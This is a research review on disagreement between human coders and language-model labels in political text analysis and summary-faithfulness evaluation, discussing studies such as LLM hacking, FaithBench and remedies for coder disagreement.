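In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when researchers use models' labels to test hypotheses. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 studies with 18 models and various prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from the reference labels.

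The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest models did so for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. For some combinations of model and prompt, the error rate exceeded 65% in tasks that involved ideology or the framing of an issue. By choosing the model and prompt that gave the desired result, a dishonest researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant result in the wrong direction for 68% of those with a true effect.

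The 31% counts conclusions that differed from the ones the reference labels supported. Another team of people would also have reached different conclusions in some cases, so the figure doesn't show how models compare with human coders. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, where a few different labels, from a model or a person, can change whether a result is significant. Baumann and colleagues show convincingly that model labels can mislead, but estimating how much worse they are than human labels would require a second human team for each task.

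Their results also show why good agreement on labels isn't enough. The risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well human coders had agreed on the task. This is compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models err more on texts that divide people, because a conclusion depends on the direction of the errors and the size of the effect as well as the number of errors. A model that makes few mistakes could still reverse a small difference between two parties if most of the mistakes favour one side.

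The evidence on how much prompts matter is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* reports that rewording a prompt can reverse a measurement of appeals to authority while leaving one of appeals to care stable. These findings are compatible, because a change that has little effect on average may have a large effect on one badly defined concept. Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes in the prompt mostly affected texts that people also disagreed about.

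Another problem is that commercial models change. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025 and asked whether researchers always need the latest model. An older open model may be somewhat less accurate, but other researchers can rerun it and check the result. By 2026 Bisbee and Spirling were among those who questioned whether human labels should still be the gold standard. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that as models match or exceed people on some tasks, researchers need to pay more attention to whether a measure captures the intended concept.

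Human coders are still valuable as a check. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues had a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. But small samples miss many real effects. Statistical corrections for the models' errors also reduced false positives, but in some cases they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

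### Asking models where parties stand

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, expect models to let scholars without large budgets analyze political texts in sophisticated ways. Political scientists already use models to estimate party positions. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, summarize several comparisons of these estimates with human ones. When models are given only a party's name, their placements follow expert surveys closely but agree least with manifesto coding. Models also tend to place extreme parties too close to the centre, and they estimate a party's position on an issue better than the importance the party gives it.

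In their own experiment, Attia and Chudziak asked seven models how important particular issues were to four parties in Japan and four in South Korea, without giving the models the manifestos. For some questions, the models had to say which of a country's four parties emphasized an issue most, and which least. For others, they had to say how much one party emphasized it, choosing from four answers that ranged from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". The reference answers came from the share of each manifesto that the Manifesto Project's coders had assigned to the issue.

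| Task | Models correct | Best result from always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58% | 22% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48% | 28% |
| Give one party's level of emphasis | 22% | 38% |

The models ranked parties fairly well, but they were worse at assigning each party a level of emphasis than someone who always chose the lowest level. They tended to overstate emphasis, rating an issue a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, compared with 34% in the reference coding. Ranking the parties by these inflated ratings still identified the party with the most or least emphasis about as well as asking the models to compare the parties directly. The experts who scored the same invented parties for the Chapel Hill surveys showed a milder form of this pattern. Nearly all of them ranked the parties correctly, but they used the numbers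 on the scale differently.

Attia and Chudziak think the models probably lack these quantities, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely state what percentage of a manifesto concerns it. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 96%. This shows the models could use the answer when they had it, but it doesn't rule out a mismatch between the wording of the levels and the percentages. The lowest level covered any issue with less than 1% of the manifesto. If nine of 1,000 quasi-sentences concerned environmental protection, a reader could fairly call that a minor mention, but under the reference coding the party had not really addressed it.

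The Economic Goals category caused an even clearer mismatch, and Attia and Chudziak left it out of their main results. Models confidently called it a core priority for parties with detailed economic programmes, which was a sensible answer to the question in ordinary English. It was wrong under the codebook. The Project's coders had put little text in the category because, under their rules, specific economic policies belong in other categories.

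## Experiments that try to remove disagreement

When Nakamura, Tan and Yean rewrote one of their codebooks, much of their disagreement disappeared. Researchers have tried many other remedies, from splitting texts at full stops to making coders argue with one another. Some work well, but a few raise agreement without improving the labels, and others make the labels better while agreement stays the same.

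### Cutting texts at full stops

Manifesto Project coders decide for themselves where one quasi-sentence ends and the next begins, and they still disagree after correction. In *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012) used results from the Project's own training, in which coders who did especially badly received corrections and tried again. They counted only the second attempt for those coders. The standard deviation of 19 units in Benoit's slides appears to come from the same test, so it probably understates how much the coders differed at first.

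One way to remove disagreement about units is to divide the text at punctuation marks, into natural sentences. A natural sentence ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and a bullet point also counts as a sentence. A computer can apply this rule, which eliminates disagreement about units. The rule also produces fewer units than division into quasi-sentences. An extract from a 1999 Liberal Democrat manifesto for the European elections has 83 natural sentences but 112 quasi-sentences in the official division.

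When each natural sentence is coded as one unit, a sentence with several statements gets only one label. To measure the loss, researchers took 15 manifestos with 8,481 quasi-sentences. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011) explains that trained coders had already marked the units and labels by hand on the pages. The researchers then gave each natural sentence the label of its first quasi-sentence, its last, or one picked at random. Under all three rules, the share of text in each category correlated with the original share at 0.98 or 0.99.

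Those correlations are between totals, and the match is weaker for single sentences. In the five-sentence New Zealand passage, the statements on joblessness, full employment and the dignity of labour are all in one sentence. If that sentence gets its first label, Productivity, the passage scores +20 on the left-right index. If it gets its last, Labour Groups, the passage scores 0, as it did before. Such differences largely cancel out over a whole manifesto, and Däubler and colleagues say they assume that only totals matter, but someone checking a single sentence in a summary can't make that assumption.

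The experiment also compares each coder's labels with a thinned-out version of the same labels. It shows that longer units preserve the totals, but it doesn't show that two coders would agree more often on each unit's label. They might agree less. For example, one sentence from Australia's National Party calls environmental sustainability the "matching twin" of production sustainability. The Project's coder treated this as one unit about environmental protection, but Däubler and colleagues point out that another coder could have found two units, the first about productivity. If the rule makes the sentence one unit, these coders will agree on the number of units but may disagree about the label.

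### Hiding the party's name

Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested whether coders read their beliefs about a party into its words. They had ten coders each label 200 manifesto statements on immigration, and varied the party names attached to the statements. If the same words get different labels under different names, the difference must come from what coders already think of the parties. The names affected the coding, as manifesto titles did in the trial by Benoit, Conway and colleagues.

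Hiding party names is easy and removes the cue that causes this bias, but it can lower agreement between coders. Suppose ten coders read a promise of "an orderly system" and see that it comes from a party known for opposing immigration. All ten might label it restrictive. Without the name, perhaps six would call it restrictive and four neutral, and two coders picked at random would then agree only 47% of the time. The second set of labels is still a better record of what the sentence says than the labels from coders who saw the name, whose perfect agreement came from their shared opinion of the party.

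Whether the party's name is a bias or useful context depends on the question. A coder judging where the party stands has good reason to use it, but one reporting what the document says should do so only where the text cannot be understood otherwise, as when a party praises "our record in office".

### Short lessons and long codebooks

When agreement among coders is low, most research teams give them more instruction. In *Better Crowdcoding*, Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) tested two kinds of instruction. Their coders labelled each of 30 online posts as civil or uncivil. Everyone saw a brief description of both labels. Some coders also received a 572-word codebook with examples and common mistakes, some practised on seven posts and got an explanation of the right answer after each, and some did both. The researchers ran the experiment once with 217 students and once with 677 paid online workers.

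| Instruction | Alpha, students | Alpha, online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brief descriptions only | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Codebook | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Practice | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Codebook and practice | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Agreement hardly changed, but the online workers' accuracy, measured against labels from a trained team, rose from 67% with brief descriptions to 73% with both kinds of instruction. Accuracy can rise while agreement stays the same. If 40% of coders recognize an uncivil post before training and 60% do so afterwards, accuracy on that post rises by 20 points, but two coders picked at random agree 52% of the time in both cases. Anyone who judged the training by alpha would have concluded that it was useless.

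Instruction improved accuracy, but it also made coders more likely to call any post uncivil, so they did better on the uncivil posts and worse on the civil ones. Half the posts in the experiment were uncivil. Where incivility is rare, the same shift could add more errors than it removes. Judges of AI summaries could likewise become more likely to call any summary unfaithful if they are taught mostly with examples of misrepresentation.

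Nakamura and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a codebook, but they had rewritten theirs after seeing where it failed. The extra pages in the civility experiment elaborated on a definition that coders already had, and the whole session took only about 15 minutes. The four undergraduates on the trained team used the same codebook, worked with one of the researchers and reached an alpha of 0.77 when they coded independently. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the undergraduates' posts came from a larger collection, while Budak and colleagues picked the 30 test posts partly to include difficult ones. Still, testing coders after a quick read of a codebook shows little about how well they could use it with practice.

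### More readers

If coders can't agree, a researcher can take a majority vote. Budak and colleagues used their data to simulate votes by groups of one to 31 coders. Groups of three online workers who had practised were right 77% of the time, and larger groups did slightly better. Among workers who had seen only the brief descriptions, groups of five did best, and the largest groups were about as accurate as a single worker.

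Votes go wrong in this way when most readers misjudge the same post. If each reader has a 70% chance of being right about a post, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 31 about 99% of the time. If each reader has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 31 about 13% of the time. Adding votes makes the result more predictable, but it also makes the result more likely to be wrong on a post that misleads most people.

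Adding more readers does not make them agree either. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected labels from 50 people for each of nearly 500 sentence pairs from natural language inference. Their study showed that the disagreements could not be dismissed as noise, according to *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The ChaosNLI project then collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original readers had disagreed, and people still disagreed on most of them.

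Additional readers give a better measurement of the split. Suppose 60% of all competent readers would say a hypothesis follows and 40% would say it doesn't. In a panel of five, the minority view would get the most votes about 32% of the time, and a researcher might easily mistake the split for somebody's carelessness. With 100 readers, that would happen only about 2% of the time. Two readers picked at random would agree 52% of the time whatever the size of the panel.

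### More context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also varied how much context their readers saw, and the disagreement persisted. More context can still help when a text lacks a fact that the reader needs, but people also disagree about texts that contain everything relevant. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) similarly treats context as a remedy for ambiguous cases, and clearer task rules and deliberation as remedies for differences between people. It also warns that researchers often cannot collect all the relevant context in advance.

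In a test of fidelity to a document, context has to come from the document itself. A coder puzzled by a promise on page 3 of a manifesto may find the details on page 40. If the coder looks up the party's later votes instead, the uncertainty may disappear, but the answer is no longer about what the manifesto says.

### Making coders discuss

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked which disagreements people can settle by talking. Some online workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews on which five earlier readers had split three to two. Other workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task that had official definitions.

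The workers first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three, with one dissenter in each, to argue by text chat under invented names. After two rounds of discussion, each worker answered again without seeing the others' votes. They could choose either label or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if the whole group chose the same one of the two labels. After dropouts, 308 groups remained.

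Some disagreements disappeared because a worker had missed something. One realized on rereading that the praise in a review was a joke. Others reread the definition of having lived somewhere and found that it resolved their disagreement. Groups were much less likely to resolve a case if their members blamed contradictory evidence in the text, a fuzzy definition or personal taste. In the statistical model, if everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of resolving the case were less than a quarter of what they were if nobody did. If everyone blamed personal taste, the odds were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did.

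Those figures probably exaggerate how well the causes predict the outcome. Workers named the cause after the discussion, and people who have just failed to persuade one another have a motive to call the question a matter of taste. The pattern is still plausible, since a missed detail is easy to point out and discussion can't remove a contradiction in the text.

Workers who discussed their disagreements also became more accurate than they had been before, as measured on 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only reread the texts did not improve significantly, and neither did those who saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit from rereading.

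The evidence on whether workers were persuaded or merely gave in is mixed. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents if the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave them a reason to answer alike. Groups were also more likely to agree when one member did most of the writing, which could be a sign that this member dominated the others. But these groups were also more likely to reach the right answer where there was one, perhaps because one person had often spotted the decisive detail and explained it.

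Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. In groups that began two against one, they found no significant difference between how often the group adopted the majority's label and how often it did not. This is weak evidence, because the second count includes groups that never reached agreement. The test could have given the same result even if the majority had won nearly every discussion that ended in agreement.

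The workers also never labelled new texts after their discussions, so the experiment can't show whether talking would make them agree more often on the next ones.

### Explaining a label and checking it later

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by having coders judge their own and each other's labels instead of discussing them. Four people labelled 500 inference pairs from ChaosNLI, with the option of giving a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanation for each of the 1,933 labels made sense, without seeing who had written it.

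In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. At first, one coder said that the hypothesis follows from the premise, two said that it neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, and one saw a contradiction. In the second round, all four rejected the claim that it follows, including the coder who had made it. The coder who had seen a contradiction also took that label back, but two of the others now found the explanation for it convincing.

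The researchers then recalculated agreement without the rejected labels. In one version, they dropped a label if the coder who assigned it had rejected it. In the other, they dropped a label unless at least two of the other three coders accepted it.

| Labels counted | Alpha | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their authors still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other coders accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

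Careless mistakes clearly accounted for part of the disagreement. Coders rejected about 11% of their own explained labels, a high rate given that they had justified each one. However, they were reading their colleagues' explanations at the same time, which may have helped them find some of these mistakes.

The rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because the vote removes minority readings whether or not they are mistaken. A label that only one person believes in will usually fail a vote by the other three. Of the 153 explained "neither" labels that failed at least one check, 92 failed only the vote, so the people who gave them still stood by them. Therefore, 0.50 is the better estimate of agreement when people correct only what they themselves consider errors.

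The averages also imply a minimum number of pairs that still had more than one label. After the coders had checked their own work, the 500 pairs had 749 labels between them. Since no pair can have more than three different labels, at least 125 pairs (25%) must have had two or three. After the vote by the other coders, the same calculation gives at least 71 pairs (14%). The 500 pairs came from items that had already divided readers, so both shares would be lower in ordinary text.

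### Whether the texts or the readers are responsible

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to find out whether the variation came from difficult texts or from lasting differences between people. The answer depended on what they counted as an error.

Coders' odds of error, defined as departing from the consensus, were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs. The researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels, so some of this relationship follows from their method. More usefully, sentence length and the number of words shared by premise and hypothesis predicted almost nothing, so a project can't find its divisive texts in advance by looking for long sentences.

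When an error was defined as a label that the coder later rejected, error rates varied greatly between coders but hardly at all between texts. Coders were somewhat less likely to take back a label on an ambiguous pair than on other pairs. Chew and colleagues infer that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences in how people interpret the task. But this measure also depends on how willing each coder is to admit a mistake, and there were only four coders.

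Their third analysis looked at who accepted whose explanations, and its results were more balanced. Both the texts and the readers mattered, and the data do not show that either was the main cause. For a typical pair and judge, the chance of acceptance was about 90%. By the model's estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%. Differences between the pairs were nearly as large.

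A stable difference between people may also be reducible. If one judge always demands stronger support than another, the team can agree on a threshold and practise applying it. They can also estimate each judge's strictness and correct for it, as researchers do when experts use a party scale differently. The choice of threshold has to be based on the purpose of the labels, because correcting for strictness gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another.

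### Agreement that hides ambiguity

In the civility experiment, the trained team discussed every post they disagreed on until they all agreed. If the two labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.77 would mean that two coders had disagreed on about 11% of the posts. The final labels show no disagreement. Anyone who later tests a model against them will count it as wrong when it gives an answer that one of the four coders first gave but later dropped. The team could have prevented this by publishing the original labels next to the final ones.

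Some written rules also hide ambiguity. Researchers may define their own labels however they like, so they can tell coders to count threats as incivility without overruling anything in the text. But they can't define what somebody else's sentence means, so a rule about the nearest noun would not settle what the sentence about the Chinese factory meant.

This matters especially in politics, where vagueness is often deliberate. A party whose supporters disagree has good reason to choose words they can all accept. The Australian sentence about twin forms of sustainability can please both farmers who want to produce more and voters who want to protect rivers, but it leaves unclear which goal takes priority when the two conflict. Whether or not the party intended this, even a careful coder who has to name its priority can only guess.

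Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a manifesto's statements are vague in this way, and that readers split evenly over each of them but agree about everything else. Two coders will then agree on 95% of the statements. The real share of vague statements must vary by party and subject. Whatever the share, training and better definitions can't remove this disagreement, because the coders have already understood the text correctly. Further context can help only if the party was clearer elsewhere in the document.

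Coders can get below this floor if their codebook specifies which side to choose, but they then attribute to the party a position it avoided taking. A label for unclear statements, like Ding and colleagues' "Ambiguous", avoids this problem but leaves the original question about the party's position unanswered. Coders can also disagree about how vague a statement must be to get that label.

Summaries can avoid this problem more easily, because they can be as vague as the source. If a model reports that the party values production and the environment equally highly and names no priority, people who disagree about the party's real position can still agree that the summary is faithful. But if the model writes that the party puts the environment first, it has added a claim that the manifesto doesn't make, and the manifesto's vagueness doesn't excuse that.

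### How much disagreement each remedy removes

There is no single rate of irreducible disagreement. For inference pairs that had already divided readers, alpha after rechecking was between 0.50 and 0.69, depending on who decided which labels to drop. For one concept in Cold War transcripts, it was about 0.64 after the codebook was rewritten. Neither result applies to ordinary manifesto sentences or to summaries. The reductions in the table can't be added together, since rereading and discussion often catch the same missed words.

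| Cause of disagreement | Remedy | Study | Measured reduction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different division into units | Natural sentences | Däubler and colleagues | Disagreement about units falls to zero | Choice of label when a sentence makes several statements |
| Beliefs about the party | Hidden party names | Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer | Removes the effect of the name; agreement may fall | Different readings of the words themselves |
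| Gaps in the codebook | Rewritten rules | Nakamura and colleagues | Alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts | Alpha of 0.64 |
| Unfamiliar concept | Short codebook, seven practice posts or both | Budak and colleagues | Almost none in alpha; online workers' accuracy from 67% to 73% | Alpha of 0.21 to 0.25 for students, 0.38 for online workers |
| Too few readers to measure a split | 50 to 100 readers per item | Pavlick and Kwiatkowski; ChaosNLI | None; the split becomes easier to measure | Divided readers on most of the ChaosNLI items |
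| Missing context | More surrounding text | Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | Disagreement persisted | Inferences that divide readers even with context |
| Missed details and misread definitions | Discussion in small groups | Schaekermann and colleagues | Higher accuracy on sentences with known answers | Cases that workers blamed on taste, fuzzy definitions or contradictory evidence |
| Coders' own mistakes | Explaining labels and rechecking them | Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 | More than one label on at least 25% of pairs |
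| Mistakes and minority readings | Dropping labels that most other coders reject | Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Alpha from 0.35 to 0.69 | More than one label on at least 14% of pairs |
| Deliberate vagueness | A label for unclear statements | – | Not measured | The party's position, which the text leaves open |

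## Studies in which people judge faithfulness to a source

Most of the experiments on removing disagreement used tasks that only resemble checking a summary. Researchers have also studied summary checking directly, mainly to produce labelled examples for testing automatic detectors of unfaithful text. They usually report how often their judges agreed, but only as a quality check. Many of the published agreement rates therefore describe judges who had already conferred, or whom the researchers had kept because their judgements matched those of the others.

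### How researchers build the collections

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three online workers judge whether each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 summaries of news articles was true to its article. If a sentence wasn't, the workers chose from a list of error types, such as a wrong person, a wrong date or place, or a claim that appears nowhere in the article. Workers had to score above 85% on a test before starting, and the researchers continued to check them by adding sentences with planted errors. In a pilot where people rated whole summaries on a scale, they agreed with each other less than the workers who judged single sentences.

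Three workers judged whether each sentence was true to the article, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58. On average, 91% of the workers agreed with the majority, but with three workers that figure can't fall below 67%. An average of 91% implies that all three agreed on about 73% of sentences and that two workers picked at random agreed on about 82%. When all three rejected a sentence, their kappa for the type of error was only 0.39, so people can agree that a sentence is wrong without agreeing on what is wrong with it. The majority verdict matched one expert's labels much better, with a kappa of 0.86 on a small sample. This shows that voting removes many individual mistakes, but two individuals would not necessarily agree that closely.

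In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) used the whole summary as the unit. Five online workers and three experts rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the source. Across the four qualities, alpha was 0.49 for the workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then looked at each other's scores and reconsidered those that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The workers' average scores barely correlated with the experts'. The workers marked one summary down for factual consistency when its real fault was repeated words.

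Later researchers merged such collections into larger tests and had to convert the labels. *TRUE* (2022) counts a summary from SummEval as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 for consistency, so a summary scored 5, 5 and 4 counts as inconsistent. It counts a summary from FRANK as consistent if, for each sentence, most workers passed it. A three-sentence summary can therefore pass even if every worker flagged a sentence, as long as they flagged different ones.

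Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, asked 11 judges, mostly specialists in detecting unfaithful text, to mark the exact words they objected to in summaries. At least two judges read each summary. The researchers gave each summary the worst label that a judge had given any part of it. When the judges worked alone, their agreement (alpha) was as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, with the freedom to keep their first answers, alpha was between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on which labels the researchers counted. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals miss errors.

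These summaries were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had picked ones on which automatic detectors disagreed. That helps explain why the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts, so guessing gives 50%. Even a small model reached 72% on the same collection with a newer method described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

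In *STORYSUMM* (2024), experts found 19 unfaithful story summaries that the original judges had passed, but missed 11 that the original judges had caught. Two alternative ways of having people check the summaries each had a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the original labels. If two careful groups each find real errors that the other misses, much of their disagreement is reducible, and combining their findings will produce better labels than treating one group as the authority.

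Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing judges selectively. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, 787 people took a qualifying test and 167 passed. The researchers sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70, excluded judges whose scores correlated too weakly with everyone else's, and then calculated the published alpha. This is a sensible way to get clean ratings, but removing people who disagree is bound to raise agreement.

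Agreement also depends on the source. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), judges of product summaries reached an alpha of 0.70 in one round and 0.86 in the next. Faithfulness was among the qualities they agreed on most, because they could check claims against the product's listed details. Manifestos seldom contain details that make claims so easy to check.

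### Labels between faithful and unfaithful

Bao and colleagues gave their judges two labels for borderline text. "Benign" text is missing from the source, but general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. "Questionable" text is text that different people would classify differently. Everything else that the source doesn't support is "unwanted". The share of summaries flagged depends heavily on which labels count:

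| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

These are old models and deliberately difficult summaries, so the rates mean little today. But changing only the definition moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth to seventh place among ten models, because it often added accurate background that was not in the source. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swap places.

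Ding and colleagues found "benign" and "questionable" too vague to apply consistently, so they defined Out-Dependent and Ambiguous in logical terms. They reused documents from FaithBench, so some sentences have labels from both teams. One summary dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the article mentions only that the prize is in its 46th year. All the FaithBench judges passed it, but Ding and colleagues labelled it Out-Dependent because a reader has to look up the year of the 46th prize.

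Their label is less convincing in another case. An article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. The FaithBench judges unanimously called this unwanted. Ding and colleagues called it Ambiguous because of the word "its", but almost any reader would take Turkey to mean its own airspace. Judges who accept far-fetched readings can end up excusing ordinary mistakes as ambiguous.

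The procedure was otherwise strict. The two judges studied example cases and passed a quiz on hard ones. They answered the questions in the decision tree one by one, and the software blocked any final label that contradicted their answers. They had to cite a reliable web page for an Out-Dependent label and give evidence from the document for an unfaithful one. The paper reports no agreement coefficient, but it thanks a colleague for correcting dozens of labels, which shows that mistakes are common even with this many checks.

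Across all the models, 74% of sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. Most of the rest were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% fell into the two intermediate classes. GPT-5's rate of unfaithful sentences would therefore be 22% if only sentences clearly supported by the document counted as faithful, but 6% if the intermediate classes counted as faithful too.

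Ding and colleagues then tested automatic detectors, first leaving out the intermediate classes. The best detector, GPT-5 with access to web pages, caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. For DeepSeek-V3, 90% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, but it caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences. When the models had to use all the labels, they rarely recognized the intermediate cases and classified most Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

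The test conditions favored GPT-5. It was given the web pages that the human judges had collected, so the right evidence was always among them. The judges had also reconsidered their labels when a panel of models that included GPT-5 disagreed with them, which could have moved some labels towards GPT-5's. Even so, GPT-5 would be useful for choosing which sentences people should check most carefully. Among the sentences it was most confident about, which were over 60% of the total, fewer than 4% were unfaithful, so people could spend most of their time on the rest.

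### Sentences with more than one reading

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, call a summary ambiguous if it has several plausible readings that would lead to opposite verdicts. They distinguish 16 types in three main groups:

- *Implicit reasoning.* The summary draws a conclusion that a reader can't trace directly to the source. For example, a source reports that parents rescued a boy from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in".
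- *Meaning.* The wording is vague, has two grammatical readings, or is more general or more specific than the source. A "converted trawler" becomes a "fishing boat".
- *Context.* The summary separates a statement from what it was about. A source finds good evidence that cannabis relieves some conditions but little evidence for others, and the summary ends with "limited or no convincing evidence that it works".

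Professional linguists applied this scheme to 770 sentences from meeting summaries. In the final labels, 131 of the sentences (17%) are ambiguous, compared with fewer than 1% in Ding and colleagues' collection. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two schemes define ambiguity. A conclusion that follows from the document counts as supported in Ding and colleagues' scheme, but can count as ambiguous here if it is hard to trace. Only 29% of the ambiguous sentences, or about 5% of the total, were in the group concerned with meaning. The scheme also covers some sentences that many judges would call unfaithful rather than ambiguous, such as the one about cannabis, which misleads anyone who hasn't read the source.

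A better example of real ambiguity concerns Angela Merkel. According to the source, she said Europe could no longer completely depend on others, and she spoke after Donald Trump refused to recommit to the Paris climate deal. The source also says she wanted friendly relations with "Trump's America and Brexit Britain". According to the summary, she spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit".

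Two judges who read every word and understand the source could still disagree about this sentence. One could read it as saying that Brexit and Trump's comments on climate change both came before her speech. The source mentions both, so this judge would mark the sentence faithful. The other could read it as saying that Trump had commented on both subjects. The source has no comment by Trump on Brexit, so this judge would mark it unfaithful.

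A suitable rule would flag a sentence if its most natural reading goes beyond the source, because the charge of misrepresentation is about what readers of the summary will come to believe. Most readers would probably think that Trump had commented on Brexit, so the sentence should fail. If the judges couldn't agree on the most natural reading, they could show the summary to people who hadn't seen the source and ask what Trump had commented on. A more lenient rule, which requires only one supported reading, would pass the sentence. Judges using it would still need a rule about outside knowledge, because Merkel was speaking in 2017, which was "after Brexit" only if the word means the referendum and not Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020.

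### Agreement before and after adjudication

Two linguists labelled each of the 770 sentences. Two experts who knew the scheme well then read both linguists' answers and made the final decision. Koupaee and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.73 for the finished dataset and, in an appendix, about 0.40 before the experts reviewed the labels.

If each linguist had marked 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that they agreed on 83% of sentences, but that a sentence marked by one had only a 50% chance of being marked by the other. With a kappa of 0.73, that chance would be 78%.

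The higher figure can't serve as a disagreement baseline because the judges didn't work independently. Suppose two judges read 100 sentences and disagree on 20, then confer and settle 16 of them, raising their agreement from 80% to 96%. A third judge who reads the sentences alone hasn't heard their arguments and may still disagree with the final labels on about 20. An AI model labeling the sentences is in the same position. To find out whether a model disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another, researchers should compare it with the judges' first, independent answers, even if the final labels are more accurate.

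Both kappas also come from linguists' judgments of whether a sentence was ambiguous, whereas a charge of misrepresentation is about whether a sentence is faithful. There is some evidence that ambiguity and faithfulness are connected, since leaving out the ambiguous sentences raised the agreement between models and the human faithfulness labels in every setup that Koupaee and colleagues tested.

### Whole summaries and their parts

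Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary forgive an occasional false sentence. Their test starts from what would happen if people didn't. Suppose that judges pass a summary only if every sentence is faithful, and that the sentence labels are perfect. The lowest sentence label then always equals the judges' verdict, so the two correlate at exactly 1. The average of the sentence labels does slightly worse. If a summary has *M* sentences and each is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

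squared correlation of the average with the verdict = *Mp*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1))

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. If the average does at least as well as the minimum in real data, the judges probably weren't following the strict rule.

Errors in the sentence labels complicate this, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the highest error rate at which the test would still be valid, and had a person label 25 summaries from each collection to estimate how often the five models were wrong. For AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, the limit was 17.5%. The models' estimated error rates were between 12% and 16%, but the paper's table shows that all five confidence intervals extended above the limit, so the test may be invalid for that collection.

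The average did better for all five models in two other collections, but both have problems. HaluEval contains no human verdicts on its summaries. Its builders assumed that the summaries published with news articles were faithful, and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. In AggreFact-Other, the person who labelled the sample found both faithful and unfaithful sentences in only 4% of summaries. When a summary's sentences are all faithful or all unfaithful, correct scores would have the same minimum and average, so most of the difference between the two must come from the models' mistakes.

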